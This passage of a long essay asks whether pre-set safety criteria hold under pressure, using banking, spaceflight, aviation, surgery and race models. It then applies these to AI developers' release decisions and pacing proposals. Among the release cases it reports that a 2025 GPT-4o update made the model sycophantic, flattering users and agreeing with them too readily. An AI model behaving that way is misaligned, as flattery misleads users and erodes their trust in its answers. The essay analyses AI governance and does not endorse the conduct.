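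Incentives may still have mattered, because people paid to sell mortgage securities have a reason to believe that house prices will rise. The study separates sincere optimism from knowing deception, but it can't show where the optimism came from. People at an AI company who own its shares and use its models at home might also sincerely believe that the models are safe and be wrong.

### Rules for good times

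The bank managers Rajan describes might welcome a strict rule that applied to every bank, because obeying it would not make any of them look worse than the others. Managers with disaster myopia would see only its drawbacks, and their shareholders would probably agree. A rule would restrain them only if it took effect without a new decision during the boom.

Spain adopted a rule of this kind in 2000. Under its "dynamic provisions", banks had to build up reserves in good years against losses that had not yet appeared. An automatic formula based on past experience set the amounts, so the reserves grew during the boom. But in 2005, with lending rising fast, the authorities revised the rule, and on balance the change slightly loosened it for most banks. The reserves did not stop the housing boom, and although they helped cover the first losses after 2008, they were far too small for the bust.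 In 2012 Spain had to borrow from its European partners, and it used about €41 billion to rescue its banks.

International regulators agreed on a different tool in 2010, the countercyclical capital buffer. A national authority can make banks hold extra capital, normally up to 2.5 percent of their risk-weighted assets, when credit is growing too fast, and lift the requirement in a downturn. The agreement includes a numerical guide based on credit relative to GDP, but the authority makes the decision, so its officials must still recognize a boom while it is happening. The United States had never set the buffer above zero when the pandemic began in 2020. Britain announced a buffer of 0.5 percent in March 2016 and canceled it that July, after the Brexit vote and before it took effect. Britain's buffer reached 1 percent in 2018, and the Bank of England cut it to zero in March 2020. Governments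 were supporting borrowers so heavily by then that it is hard to tell how much the cut helped.

Baron and Xiong warn against using market prices as a trigger, because investors don't price in a crisis until it is too late. They consider the growth of bank credit more promising. Berger and Udell suggest that supervisors should get tougher on a bank the longer it has gone without trouble, and should send their most experienced examiners to banks with no recent problems. Supervisors wouldn't have to agree on whether the danger had grown, because they would only need to know when the bank last had a bad year.

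## Do pre-set criteria hold in spaceflight, aviation and surgery?

Launch controllers, pilots and surgeons apply the same criteria again and again, often with only minutes or seconds to decide, whereas banks and their regulators had years to loosen a limit. Their records are therefore a good test of the fourth premise behind deciding in advance, that a rule will hold when the time comes. The results vary widely. In 2026 NASA stopped fueling a rocket when a leak reached the agreed limit, while airline crews disregard one of their main landing limits at least 95 percent of the time.

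### Launch commit criteria and flight rules

NASA stops a launch countdown if any of its launch commit criteria is not met. Its *Artemis II Weather Criteria*, for example, set out the conditions in which the agency may move its Moon rocket to the pad and launch it. One long-standing criterion generally rules out a launch for 30 minutes after lightning strikes within 10 nautical miles of the flight path.

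Flight rules cover what controllers and crew will do if something fails during the mission. In the shuttle's flight rules, NASA described them as preplanned decisions designed to "minimize the amount of real-time rationalization". NASA may have meant that people judge badly under pressure, or only that a flight leaves little time to think. Apollo's flight controllers also wrote down responses so that the planning teams would agree with one another, and so that crews and controllers would have something to practice. According to Kitplanes' *Build It Better*, the first spaceflight teams had few rules when they began simulating failures, and made them up as they went. Flight rules therefore draw on many rehearsed emergencies, which a company writing its first AI safety framework doesn't have.

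In early February 2026 NASA rehearsed the countdown for Artemis II, a crewed flight around the Moon. Hydrogen leaked during fueling, and when it reached the 16 percent limit, controllers stopped the flow and reversed it. NASA put off the launch until at least March, as Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026) reports. Paul Brinkmann reported that missing the March window would probably mean hauling the rocket back to its assembly building, because technicians could not change the batteries in its upper stage at the pad. Hydrogen stayed under the limit in a second rehearsal on 19 February, according to Starlust's *Artemis II second wet dress rehearsal* (2026). The mission launched on 1 April.

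The limit held, but NASA had already raised it from the shuttle-era 4 percent to 16 percent after the uncrewed Artemis I launch in 2022, according to *NASA has a new problem to fix*. Four percent is about the lowest concentration at which hydrogen burns in ordinary air. Engineers had found in tests that hydrogen at 16 percent did not ignite in the cavity around the fuel connection, which has a system for flushing out gas.

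NASA raised the limit after a troublesome launch campaign, but it made the change between missions and ran a test that could have shown the higher level to be dangerous, rather than relying on the survival of earlier rockets. Those differences separate the change from the waivers that preceded Challenger, though the two look a lot alike to an outsider. The new limit still had some force, since the February leak was worse than any during the Artemis I campaign.

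The first crewed flight of Boeing's Starliner capsule, in June 2024, is a more complicated case. On June 1 a computer halted the countdown less than four minutes before liftoff because of a fault in the ground equipment, so nobody had to decide under pressure to stop. Starliner launched four days later with a small helium leak that NASA and Boeing had studied and accepted.

As the capsule neared the International Space Station, its thrusters began to fail. Butch Wilmore, the commander, said in an interview the following year that the flight rules called for leaving the area once two thrusters had failed, and that flight directors were already discussing a waiver. He also doubted that the capsule could have returned to Earth in that condition. Controllers recovered four of the five failed thrusters, and the capsule docked. The rule made sense only if the capsule could leave safely, so obeying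 it might have been more dangerous than waiving it.

NASA then took most of the summer to decide whether the two astronauts should come home in Starliner. No criterion could settle this, because engineers disagreed about how likely the thrusters were to fail again. Boeing considered the capsule safe, but NASA brought it back empty in September, and the astronauts returned in a SpaceX capsule in March 2025. Risk thresholds for AI face the same difficulty, as Koessler and colleagues warned.

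### The landing limit that pilots ignore

An airliner is on a "stabilized approach" if it is on the right path at the right speed, with its wheels and flaps set for landing, suitable engine power and a moderate rate of descent. Most airlines followed guidance that required it to meet all these conditions by 1,000 feet above the ground in cloud, or 500 feet in clear weather. If it fails to meet any of them below that height, most airlines require the crew to "go around", or abandon the landing, climb and try again.

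Blajev and Curtis (2017), in *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project*, a report for the nonprofit Flight Safety Foundation, reported that 3.5 to 4 percent of approaches were unstable. Crews continued 95 to 97 percent of these to a landing. So in 100,000 approaches, crews should go around for instability about 4,000 times but do so fewer than 200 times.

More recent American figures are similar. The Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *Approach and Landing Go-Around (ALG) Joint Safety Analysis and Implementation Team (JSAIT)* (2022), which used safety reports from 2015 to 2018, found that crews went around on 3 percent of unstable approaches and 16 percent of "egregious" ones. The team's *Improving Pilot Go-Around Decision Making and Outcomes* (2024) reports that the rate for egregious cases recently rose to 18 percent.

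This matters for safety, though perhaps less than Blajev and Curtis suggest. They cite a finding that a go-around could have prevented 83 percent of runway excursions, in which an aircraft leaves the runway, and conclude that going around could prevent 54 percent of all accidents. They get 54 percent by applying the 83 percent to every approach and landing accident. Excursions are only about a third of all accidents by the report's figures, so counting them alone would lower the share of accidents prevented to 27 percent. About half of the excursions also followed a stable approach and went wrong only during the landing.

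The project surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why crews continue. Pilots who had recently experienced both a go-around and an unstable landing were randomly assigned to describe one of them.

| Average rating | Pilots recalling a go-around | Pilots recalling an unstable landing |
|---|---|---|
| The instability was risky or unmanageable (1–6) | 4.20 | 2.36 |
| Fatigue was present (1–6) | 2.75 | 2.92 |
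| Commercial pressure to land influenced the decision (1–4) | 1.43 | 1.60 |
| Peer or professional pressure influenced it (1–4) | 1.55 | 1.81 |
| We should not have made that decision (1–6) | 1.43 | 4.15 |

Pilots who landed were no more tired than those who went around, and reported only slightly more pressure. They mostly thought they could handle the situation. Many later regretted landing, even though they generally described the landing as normal. Regret without new evidence is what we would expect if their judgment had been briefly distorted. But these pilots were recalling events from about three years earlier. They also knew they had broken company policy, and may have regretted that more than the risk.

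Some of the difference in perceived risk also reflected a real difference in risk. Choosing the event at random made the two groups of pilots comparable, but their flights still differed. Pilots recalling a go-around more often reported wind shear (20 percent against 13) and a contaminated runway, such as one covered in snow or standing water (12 percent against 6).

### A bad criterion or weak will?

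Many pilots who continued their approach thought the criteria were unrealistic, with some justification. Pilots in the survey generally wanted to be on the right path by about 800 feet, but believed they could correct speed and descent rate until about 500. The old guidance was also inconsistent. On a circling approach, where the aircraft maneuvers near the airport to line up with a runway, the pilot didn't have to level the wings until 300 feet. Going around is also risky, and by crews' accounts, one go-around in ten has a potentially hazardous outcome. An aircraft that is slightly too fast at 900 feet may be safer if it continues and slows down than if it goes around.

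For such approaches, low compliance is partly due to flaws in the criterion itself. Blajev and Curtis proposed replacing it with a rule based on three heights. Crews would set the wheels and flaps by 1,000 feet and be fully stable by 500, but would have to go around only if they were unstable at 300 feet or below.

A badly set limit can't explain everything, though. If pilots ignored the rule only where it made no sense, they would go around from most of the egregious approaches, but they continue more than 80 percent of them. A couple of airlines also told the project that their compliance was close to 100 percent, which suggests that crews can follow these policies. The American team found that compliance varied more between airlines than with anything else it examined, but it couldn't say whether training, culture or something else was responsible.

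Air Canada has tried something like the proposed change. *Stabilized Approach, Landing and Go-Around (SALGA)*, a slide presentation from the airline with data up to 2023, describes how it kept 500 feet as the target for being stable but set a separate limit of 200 feet. The presentation reports a 74 percent fall in unstable approaches continued to landing, although the rates on the same slide (1.10 in 2019 and 0.36 later) imply 67 percent. Part of the fall may come from the new definition, since a crew that is unstable at 400 feet and stable at 200 no longer breaks the limit. But crews also seem to have flown better. Between 1,000 and 200 feet, aircraft were well above the correct path less than a quarter as often as in 2019. The airline introduced the system as the pandemic began, which complicates the comparison.

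Air Canada also changed how far along the runway an aircraft may touch down. From 2021 to 2023, 153 landings were beyond 3,000 feet, but only two were beyond the new limit, which depends on the aircraft's performance and can be as much as 4,000 feet. If the extra distance is safe, the change avoids unnecessary go-arounds, but if not, 151 landings that should have served as warnings no longer count as breaches. The number of breaches would fall either way, so fewer reported breaches after a safety framework is rewritten are similarly weak evidence that safety has improved.

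### Flying into storms

Storm avoidance is a looser standard than a landing limit, but it makes pressure easier to study because researchers can compare what pilots did without relying on the pilots' own accounts. Rhoda and Pawlak (1999), in *An Assessment of Thunderstorm Penetrations and Deviations by Commercial Aircraft*, combined radar and flight records from nine stormy days in 1997 around Dallas and Fort Worth. Arriving aircraft encountered storm cells nearly 2,000 times and flew through them in about two-thirds of those encounters.

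Air traffic controllers had a rule of thumb that pilots avoid rain of level 3 or higher on a six-level scale. The rule predicted pilots' behavior fairly well more than 25 kilometers from the airport. Closer in, it failed, and the best prediction was that pilots would fly through whatever rain was there.

| Situation in heavy weather | Share that flew through |
|---|---|
| No aircraft on the same route in the past ten minutes | 26% (79 of 298) |
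| Another aircraft within the past ten minutes | 56% (344 of 610) |
| Same, within 25 km of the airport | 96% (211 of 220) |
| Over 25 km out, not running late | 18% (31 of 175) |
| Over 25 km out, running more than 15 minutes late | 39% (14 of 36) |

Rhoda and Pawlak also report a larger effect of lateness over the whole area, 51 percent against 15, but the counts behind those figures can't be right. Subtracting them from the totals for leading and following aircraft leaves 300 encounters by flights without schedule data, 305 of which would have gone through the storm. The comparison far from the airport doesn't have this problem.

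A pilot may have good reason to follow another aircraft, because an uneventful flight through the same air minutes earlier is evidence that the route is safe. That evidence goes out of date quickly, since dangerous winds can develop between one aircraft and the next. Late crews may have had less fuel for a detour, or may have been late because storms had already blocked the easier routes. The figures are consistent with schedule pressure and the example of others weakening a standard, but they don't rule out sensible reasons to continue.

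Pilots also avoided fewer storms at night. They flew around 31 percent of the storms with frequent lightning at night, compared with 60 percent by day. Rhoda and Pawlak found no significant difference between airlines, whereas the later go-around figures did differ by airline.

Near the airport, pilots may also have relied on wind alerts that the study did not include. But waiting until the last minute to abandon an approach could be worse than either landing or turning back early. Several times, storms had already filled the usual escape routes when the first crew abandoned its approach. Some aircraft then turned sharply into very heavy rain and microbursts, which are violent downdrafts. A criterion helps only if it applies while there is still a safe way out, as Starliner's crew also discovered.

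### Surgical checklists

Operating teams go through the 19 items on the World Health Organization's surgical checklist aloud at three pauses: before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. The team confirms, for instance, that it has the right patient and that the patient has received any antibiotics needed. If it can't confirm an item, the team is supposed to deal with the problem before continuing.

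*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) followed 3,733 patients at eight hospitals around the world before the hospitals introduced the checklist, and 3,955 afterwards. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent, and complications from 11 to 7 percent. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) examined more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals. Deaths within 30 days fell from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

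The studies conflict less than they seem to. The eight-hospital study had no comparison group, so other improvements made at the same time may have contributed to its result, and researchers helped the hospitals introduce the checklist. The Ontario result is compatible with anything from a 20 percent reduction in the odds of death to a 3 percent increase. A benefit as large as the first study's is very unlikely there, but a smaller, worthwhile one is possible.

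Ontario's hospitals reported using the checklist in more than 90 percent of operations. Such figures may be very weak evidence of what happened in the operating room. In *Implementing a surgical checklist* (2012), Levy and colleagues observed 142 operations on children at a hospital that had recorded the checks before incision as complete every time. On average, teams carried out 4 of the 13 checks, and no team did all of them.

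Pickering and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations in British hospitals for *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist in UK operating theatres*. Teams attempted the checklist's pause before incision in 87 percent of operations, but covered all the required information in only 55 percent of those attempts. The final pause comes after the surgery, when stopping to talk probably feels like a formality, and teams attempted it in 9 percent of operations.

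Poor use could explain the Ontario result, so the checklist may still be useful. Haugen and colleagues introduced it to surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals in random order, and complications fell from 19.9 to 11.5 percent (*Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*, 2015). But even in the original eight hospitals, teams completed all six tracked safety steps for only 57 percent of patients, up from 34 percent. That increase alone seems unlikely to have nearly halved deaths.

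### Who stops, and who counts

A clear number is not enough to make people obey a criterion. An airspeed limit is as unambiguous as a hydrogen limit, yet pilots still ignore it. NASA's controllers probably obeyed the hydrogen limit partly because watching for it was their main task, while a pilot has to notice a problem, judge it and fly the aircraft at the same time. Stopping was also easier for NASA because this was a rehearsal and another would follow.

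Fear of punishment doesn't seem to keep pilots from going around. Among the randomly assigned pilots, at most 7 percent said their company reprimanded people for going around. But only about half said it reprimanded people for continuing an unstable approach, so a pilot could expect no reprimand either way. Go-arounds are also rare enough that a crew may feel they are exceptional, whereas launch teams often postpone launches.

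It helps if someone else can call for a stop. Among pilots who went around, 56 percent remembered someone urging the crew to do so, compared with 13 percent of those who landed. But a junior first officer may hesitate to challenge a captain. Blajev and Curtis therefore recommend a spoken check on every approach, with the pilot who is not flying announcing either "stabilized" or "not stabilized". If crew members speak only when something is wrong, silence can mean that all is well, that nobody noticed a problem, or that someone is afraid to mention it. Blajev and Curtis place the most hope in automatic alerts, which work even when crew members are afraid to speak up.

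Managers can overestimate compliance with a rule even when crews break it nearly every time. The project also surveyed 128 airline managers. Those who estimated their own airline's compliance gave an average of 34 percent, and those who reported a figure from flight data gave 44 percent. The industry's rate was about 3 percent. A few may have worked for airlines with unusually high compliance. Fewer than one in five people who opened the survey completed it, and those who did were probably more interested in the subject than most.

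Monitoring software may have misled the managers. Many airlines had programmed it to report an approach only if it broke two or more criteria, although company policy required a go-around after one. Pilots could reasonably infer that management didn't care about a single breach. Blajev and Curtis want airlines to set compliance targets and follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the crew, which should make pilots more willing to explain what happened.

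An accurate count of compliance also needs a source other than the people who are supposed to comply. Aircraft record their speed and height automatically, so an airline can find out its true compliance rate. The children's hospital had only the forms its own teams had filled in. An AI developer that reports on its own compliance is in much the same position as that hospital, unless outsiders can see the test results and the reasons for each exception.

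## Bad judgment or a reasonable response to a race?

No competing crew gains when an airline crew abandons a landing, but an AI developer that holds back a model may lose customers, staff and investors to a company that releases one. So managers who release a model that an earlier rule would have stopped may be making a mistake by their own standards, or they may be right that delay would let a rival take the lead.

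The usual argument for precommitment applies only to bad judgment, but economists have another that works even when nobody makes a mistake.

### Committing without expecting an error

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott showed that a government can gain by binding itself even if it will always know the facts, keep the same aims and choose the best option available. In one of their examples, it would be better if nobody built houses on a flood plain, but any houses built there would be worth protecting.

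Suppose, with invented numbers, that the houses are worth 5 to their owners, floods would cost the owners 10, and a dam would cost taxpayers 8. Once the houses are there, the government should build the dam, because it costs less than the floods would. The owners can foresee this, so they build the houses, and society ends up 3 worse off than if the plain had stayed empty. If the government could bind itself never to build the dam, the owners would expect to lose 5 and would stay away.

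Nobody here is excited or short-sighted. The trouble is that people act early on what they expect the government to do later, and a government that decides case by case can't change those expectations. Kydland and Prescott found the same problem in inflation policy. In their model, unemployment is

*u* = λ(*x*ᵉ − *x*) + *u*\*,

where *x* is inflation, *x*ᵉ is the inflation people expect, *u*\* is the normal rate of unemployment and λ is a positive constant. The government can reduce unemployment by creating more inflation than people expect. But people know this and expect the extra inflation, so the country gets higher prices and no extra jobs.

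Researchers who expect their company to find a way to release any finished model may have less reason to make it safe early in training. A believable promise to shelve unsafe models would change how they work long before a launch. It might also slow a rival that is rushing only because it expects the company to rush.

These benefits depend on other people believing the promise, whereas a rule to guard against bad judgment works just as well if nobody outside the company knows about it. Publicity can also backfire, because it shows rivals where the company will stop and they can overtake it.

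### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) calculated how much risk rational teams would take in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

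Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill decides the race, so a team gains little by cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case the cut makes its AI less safe, at a cost of ε/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

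*s* = µ/(*en*),

and the team takes full precautions if this comes to 1 or more.

If the teams can see one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose *e* = 1 and the lead is 0.4. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the second team could win by choosing one just below 0.1, and it would prefer a success rate of nearly 10 percent to losing. The leader therefore lowers its safety level to 0.4, where the second team could win only by taking no precautions, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader then wins, with a 60 percent chance of disaster. It can choose complete safety and still win only if its lead is 1 or more.

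Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these probabilities of disaster for µ = 2 and *e* = 1:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Having more teams or more information makes the race more dangerous here, though both effects have exceptions. For instance, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams lower the risk because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that cut corners.

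The result about information complicates Saunders's advice to check how close a rival really is. A developer that finds itself far ahead has time to be careful, but one that finds a rival close behind has a reason to take more risk.

None of these teams misjudges anything, but bad judgment could increase the risk by raising their enmity, *e*. With two fully informed teams, the risk is 23 percent when *e* is 0.5 and 42 percent when it is 1. Competitive arousal could make teams whose enmity should be 0.5 act as if it were 1, and they would then run nearly twice the risk they would choose if they thought clearly.

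The model has a single winner, and the risk is taken only once. Real developers release many AI systems and can learn from earlier ones, so the model's percentages are no guide to the actual danger. But the model does show that careful, well-informed people could run very large risks.

### Races in structural biology

Scientists race to publish first, and structural biology offers an unusually good way to measure how this affects their work. Structural biologists determine the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used characteristics known beforehand to predict how often other scientists would cite each structure, then compared projects at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with projects at the 10th.

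The promising projects were more likely to involve a race. Scientists finished them over two months sooner, and the work was about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality.

Quality might also be lower because important proteins are harder to work on. To check, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded "structural genomics" groups. These groups' job is to deposit a wide variety of structures, and they publish only about 20 percent of them in journals. Their more promising projects were also lower in quality, but the difference was smaller. By this comparison, competition shortened the promising projects by more than four months and lowered their quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

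Hill and Stein also ran an experiment that varied only the chance of competition. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with good preliminary results, and told them at random that the chance of another team working on something very similar was either below 10 percent or above 90 percent. The 309 who responded expected to take 17 months without a likely competitor and 11 months with one. With a likely competitor, they also planned slightly fewer checks, lowering an index of six checks by 3.4 percent. In a larger survey of 8,237 researchers, those in every field planned to hurry when they expected competition, and those in most fields planned fewer checks.

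These scientists cut the time by a third even though they were filling in a questionnaire about an imaginary project, so a hot state is unlikely to explain the cut. The simpler explanation is that scientists know their field rewards whoever publishes first.

Each scientist's choices were reasonable, but the combined result was wasteful. Other researchers later recovered about three quarters of the lost quality, but they usually had to repeat the experiment from the beginning. Hill and Stein estimate the cost at $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. An AI developer might not get a second try after a serious enough accident.

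### People playing an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race game online in pairs. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, and players who tied split the prize.

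The winner of the race could lose everything if she had played Unsafe. The chance rose in proportion to how often she had done so, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A player who lost the race kept her small earnings from each round and faced no such risk.

A clear-headed player would find it hard to stay safe alone, as the payoffs show for a nine-round race (the average length) with a maximum risk of 90 percent.

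| What the players do | First player expects | Second player expects |
|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 |
| First plays Unsafe once, second never | 99 | 8.6 |
| Each plays Unsafe once, in different rounds | 54 | 54 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 6.8 | 6.8 |

A single Unsafe move wins the whole prize at a 10 percent risk. Copying that move raises the other player's expected earnings from 8.6 to 54, so she could choose it without being frightened or excited.

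In the experiment, people tended to copy their opponents. For someone who was level in the race and had just played Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just played Unsafe. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. Being ahead made people who had been playing Safe less likely to switch to Unsafe, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses (p = 0.048 and p = 0.113). Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test either effect. The results didn't support their planned hypotheses. People's general taste for risk didn't predict their choices, and they played Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent.

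That last result looks more like bad judgment. Two players who always choose Unsafe can each expect 27 units if the maximum risk is 60 percent but only 6.8 if it is 90 percent, so the difference should have mattered to them. Players may therefore have responded sensibly to their rivals but been careless about the danger. Since everyone had a rival, the experiment can't show how people would have played without one.

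### What a promise can do alone

A one-sided promise can protect a company from its own mistakes, but in a race it may only let rivals get ahead. A player who commits to always playing Safe ends up with 8.6 units if her opponent cheats once, while a rule that held both players to Safe would give each of them 59.

A conditional promise to stay safe as long as the rival does is less exposed than an unconditional one. Fernández Domingos and Han simulated a population of players who gradually adopt whichever strategies earn more. With a maximum risk of 90 percent and strong pressure to imitate success, starting Safe and then copying the opponent did best. At lower risks, strategies that began with Unsafe did better. Conditional promises thus seem to work best when recklessness harms the reckless player, but much of the harm from a dangerous AI model would fall on other people.

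Each side also has to know what the other is doing. OpenAI's 2025 framework is conditional on what rivals do, because it left room to match a rival's risky release. If every developer had such a clause, one risky release could free them all from their commitments. A law would remove the need to trust competitors, but only the competitors it covers.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks one company's restraint can still lead others to follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which good practices attract staff, so competitors copy them to keep up. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and reports that those companies soon take an interest in it. This is plausible for practices that take little time or money. Rivals seem less likely to copy a long delay, since they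 could gain more by using the time to catch up.

### The proposals of 2026

The people building frontier models have increasingly described their problem as a race. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories said that no company could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

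The statement calls for precommitment. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, Mowshowitz defends it by arguing that unless companies and governments prepare now, they will be unable to coordinate in time or will have to do it by much worse means. The call doesn't rest on a fear of judging badly later.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a law that would, among other things, make companies at or near the frontier wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days and announced that Anthropic would voluntarily wait 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). According to Parekh's (2026) newsletter summary in *AI*, Anthropic can still use the new model for safety and security work during that time, and Amodei calls the voluntary steps experiments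 rather than permanent commitments.

A race incentive would produce this gap between the two-week and 60-day waits. If Amodei mainly feared that Anthropic's staff would get carried away with a new model, he would have as much reason to make them wait 60 days without a law as with one. Two weeks might be long enough for excitement to fade, but it would do little to slow the race. The short wait may have other explanations, such as a cautious trial, and Amodei has said it could get longer.

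*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In September, OpenAI had canceled the planned October release of a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after poor results in alignment tests, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. So companies can slow down alone, but they risk losing users or ground to competitors. The signatories' claim is too strong if it means that no company can delay alone, but it is more convincing about delays long enough to lose the lead.

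Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait per model generation hopelessly inadequate. He supposes six more generations once AI begins to improve itself, so the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. He wants developers to stop. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Karnofsky has also argued against pausing unilaterally.

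In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) responded to an earlier essay by Amodei by asking who should set the pace, and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leading company might well like a rule that froze everyone's position. This objection has more force against letting the leading company draft the rules than against the waiting period, because the wait would apply to whoever had the much stronger model and would give the others time to catch up.

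Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that OpenAI made the right decision but should not have been the one to make it. He wants governments to judge whether models are safe enough to release, because companies that are behind have strong incentives to ignore safety concerns. His argument doesn't depend on whether managers are confused or clear-headed.

### Telling them apart

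Several observations could help to separate bad judgment from a race incentive.

| Observation | If judgment is bad | If managers are responding to a race |
|---|---|---|
| The launch date moves but the rival's plans don't | Standards slip as the new date approaches | Little changes |
| The rival falls far behind but the launch date stays | Standards still slip, unless rivalry caused the excitement | Managers test more and accept delays |
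| The same people review the same evidence a month later, with the rival still close | Many reverse their decision | Most stand by it |
| Managers may bind their own company but not its rivals | Those who know their weakness accept | They refuse, or accept only a mild limit |
| Managers privately estimate the danger | Their estimates are lower than those of outsiders with the same evidence | Their estimates match the outsiders', but they accept more risk |

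Some of these signs are ambiguous. Managers who overrate their self-control will also refuse a one-sided rule, so a refusal doesn't prove they are responding to a race. Private estimates can reflect wishful thinking as well as launch-week excitement. They are still worth collecting because public statements are a poor guide to what people believe. The records of securitization managers' own home purchases were worth collecting for the same reason.

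A race incentive and the excitement of rivalry are the hardest pair to tell apart, because both should weaken as the rival falls behind. An experiment modeled on Hill and Stein's survey could help. Researchers would give safety staff at AI companies the same file of test results and ask them whether to release the model. They would randomly vary whether the launch was a week or three months away and whether the nearest rival was one month or a year behind. They would also state in the file that missing the launch date would do no commercial harm in itself, since a real deadline may matter for good commercial reasons.

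If the launch date changed people's answers, that would point to bad judgment. If the rival's position changed them, the researchers could repeat the exercise with some staff in a quiet month and others in the week of a real launch. A similar effect in both groups would suggest a calculated response to the race, while a much larger effect in launch week would suggest excitement.

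## What AI release decisions show

Without such an experiment, the evidence about AI companies has to come from the releases themselves. Five questions apply to each release, though outsiders can rarely answer all of them: whether managers had fixed a launch date, whether a particular rival was close, whether managers cut testing short, whether they overruled people who objected, and whether a rule written earlier applied.

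### Hurried tests, 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was then five months old. In July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI's leaders had set the date in advance and that the safety team had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risk into one week. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch was stressful for its teams.

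OpenAI faced a fixed launch date and a rival in this case, and testing was compressed, but the company did not break its rule. It later published an overall rating of "medium", the highest at which its framework allowed a release. The framework limited how dangerous a released model could be but set no minimum time for testing it. OpenAI could therefore shorten the tests to meet the launch date without anyone having to ask for a waiver.

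In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving some testers only days to examine its newest models, including o3. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, and one of them recalled that they found some dangerous abilities only after two months. OpenAI said automation had made its testing more efficient. That is a fair defense for known dangers, but nobody can automate a test for a danger they haven't thought of.

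OpenAI released o3 on 16 April, a day after revising its Preparedness Framework. In the new text, OpenAI said it was releasing better models more often and so needed tests that could keep up, along with occasional, slower expert studies. OpenAI had changed the rule to suit the pace of its releases, although better testing methods may also have justified the change.

Nine days after releasing o3, OpenAI updated GPT-4o and made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI, its standard tests and user trials had looked good, but some expert testers had felt the model's behavior was slightly off. Managers released the update anyway, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision.

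There is no fixed date or rival in that account. The managers' mistake was to trust test scores over their testers' judgment. None of the tests measured flattery, so a rule that tied release to the scores would have led to the same result. OpenAI then promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a launch even when the test scores were good. This gave its staff more discretion to stop a launch, but no more discretion to approve one.

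The clearest reports of a race are about GPT-5.2. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and about two weeks later Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. GPT-5.2 followed on 11 December. The Wall Street Journal reported that executives had overruled some employees who wanted a later release. Those employees reportedly wanted more time to improve the model, which is not the same as objecting on safety grounds. OpenAI said it had been working on the model for many months and that the code red did not explain the release date.

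### Other developers

Google DeepMind and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, both released models before publishing the safety documents that outsiders expected. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published a short safety document about three weeks later. It explained the delay by saying that the first version was experimental. xAI missed its own May 2025 deadline for a finished safety framework. It released Grok 4 in July and published the framework and the model's safety report in August. Late reports keep outsiders from checking the safety tests before launch, though they don't show that the tests themselves were late or hurried.

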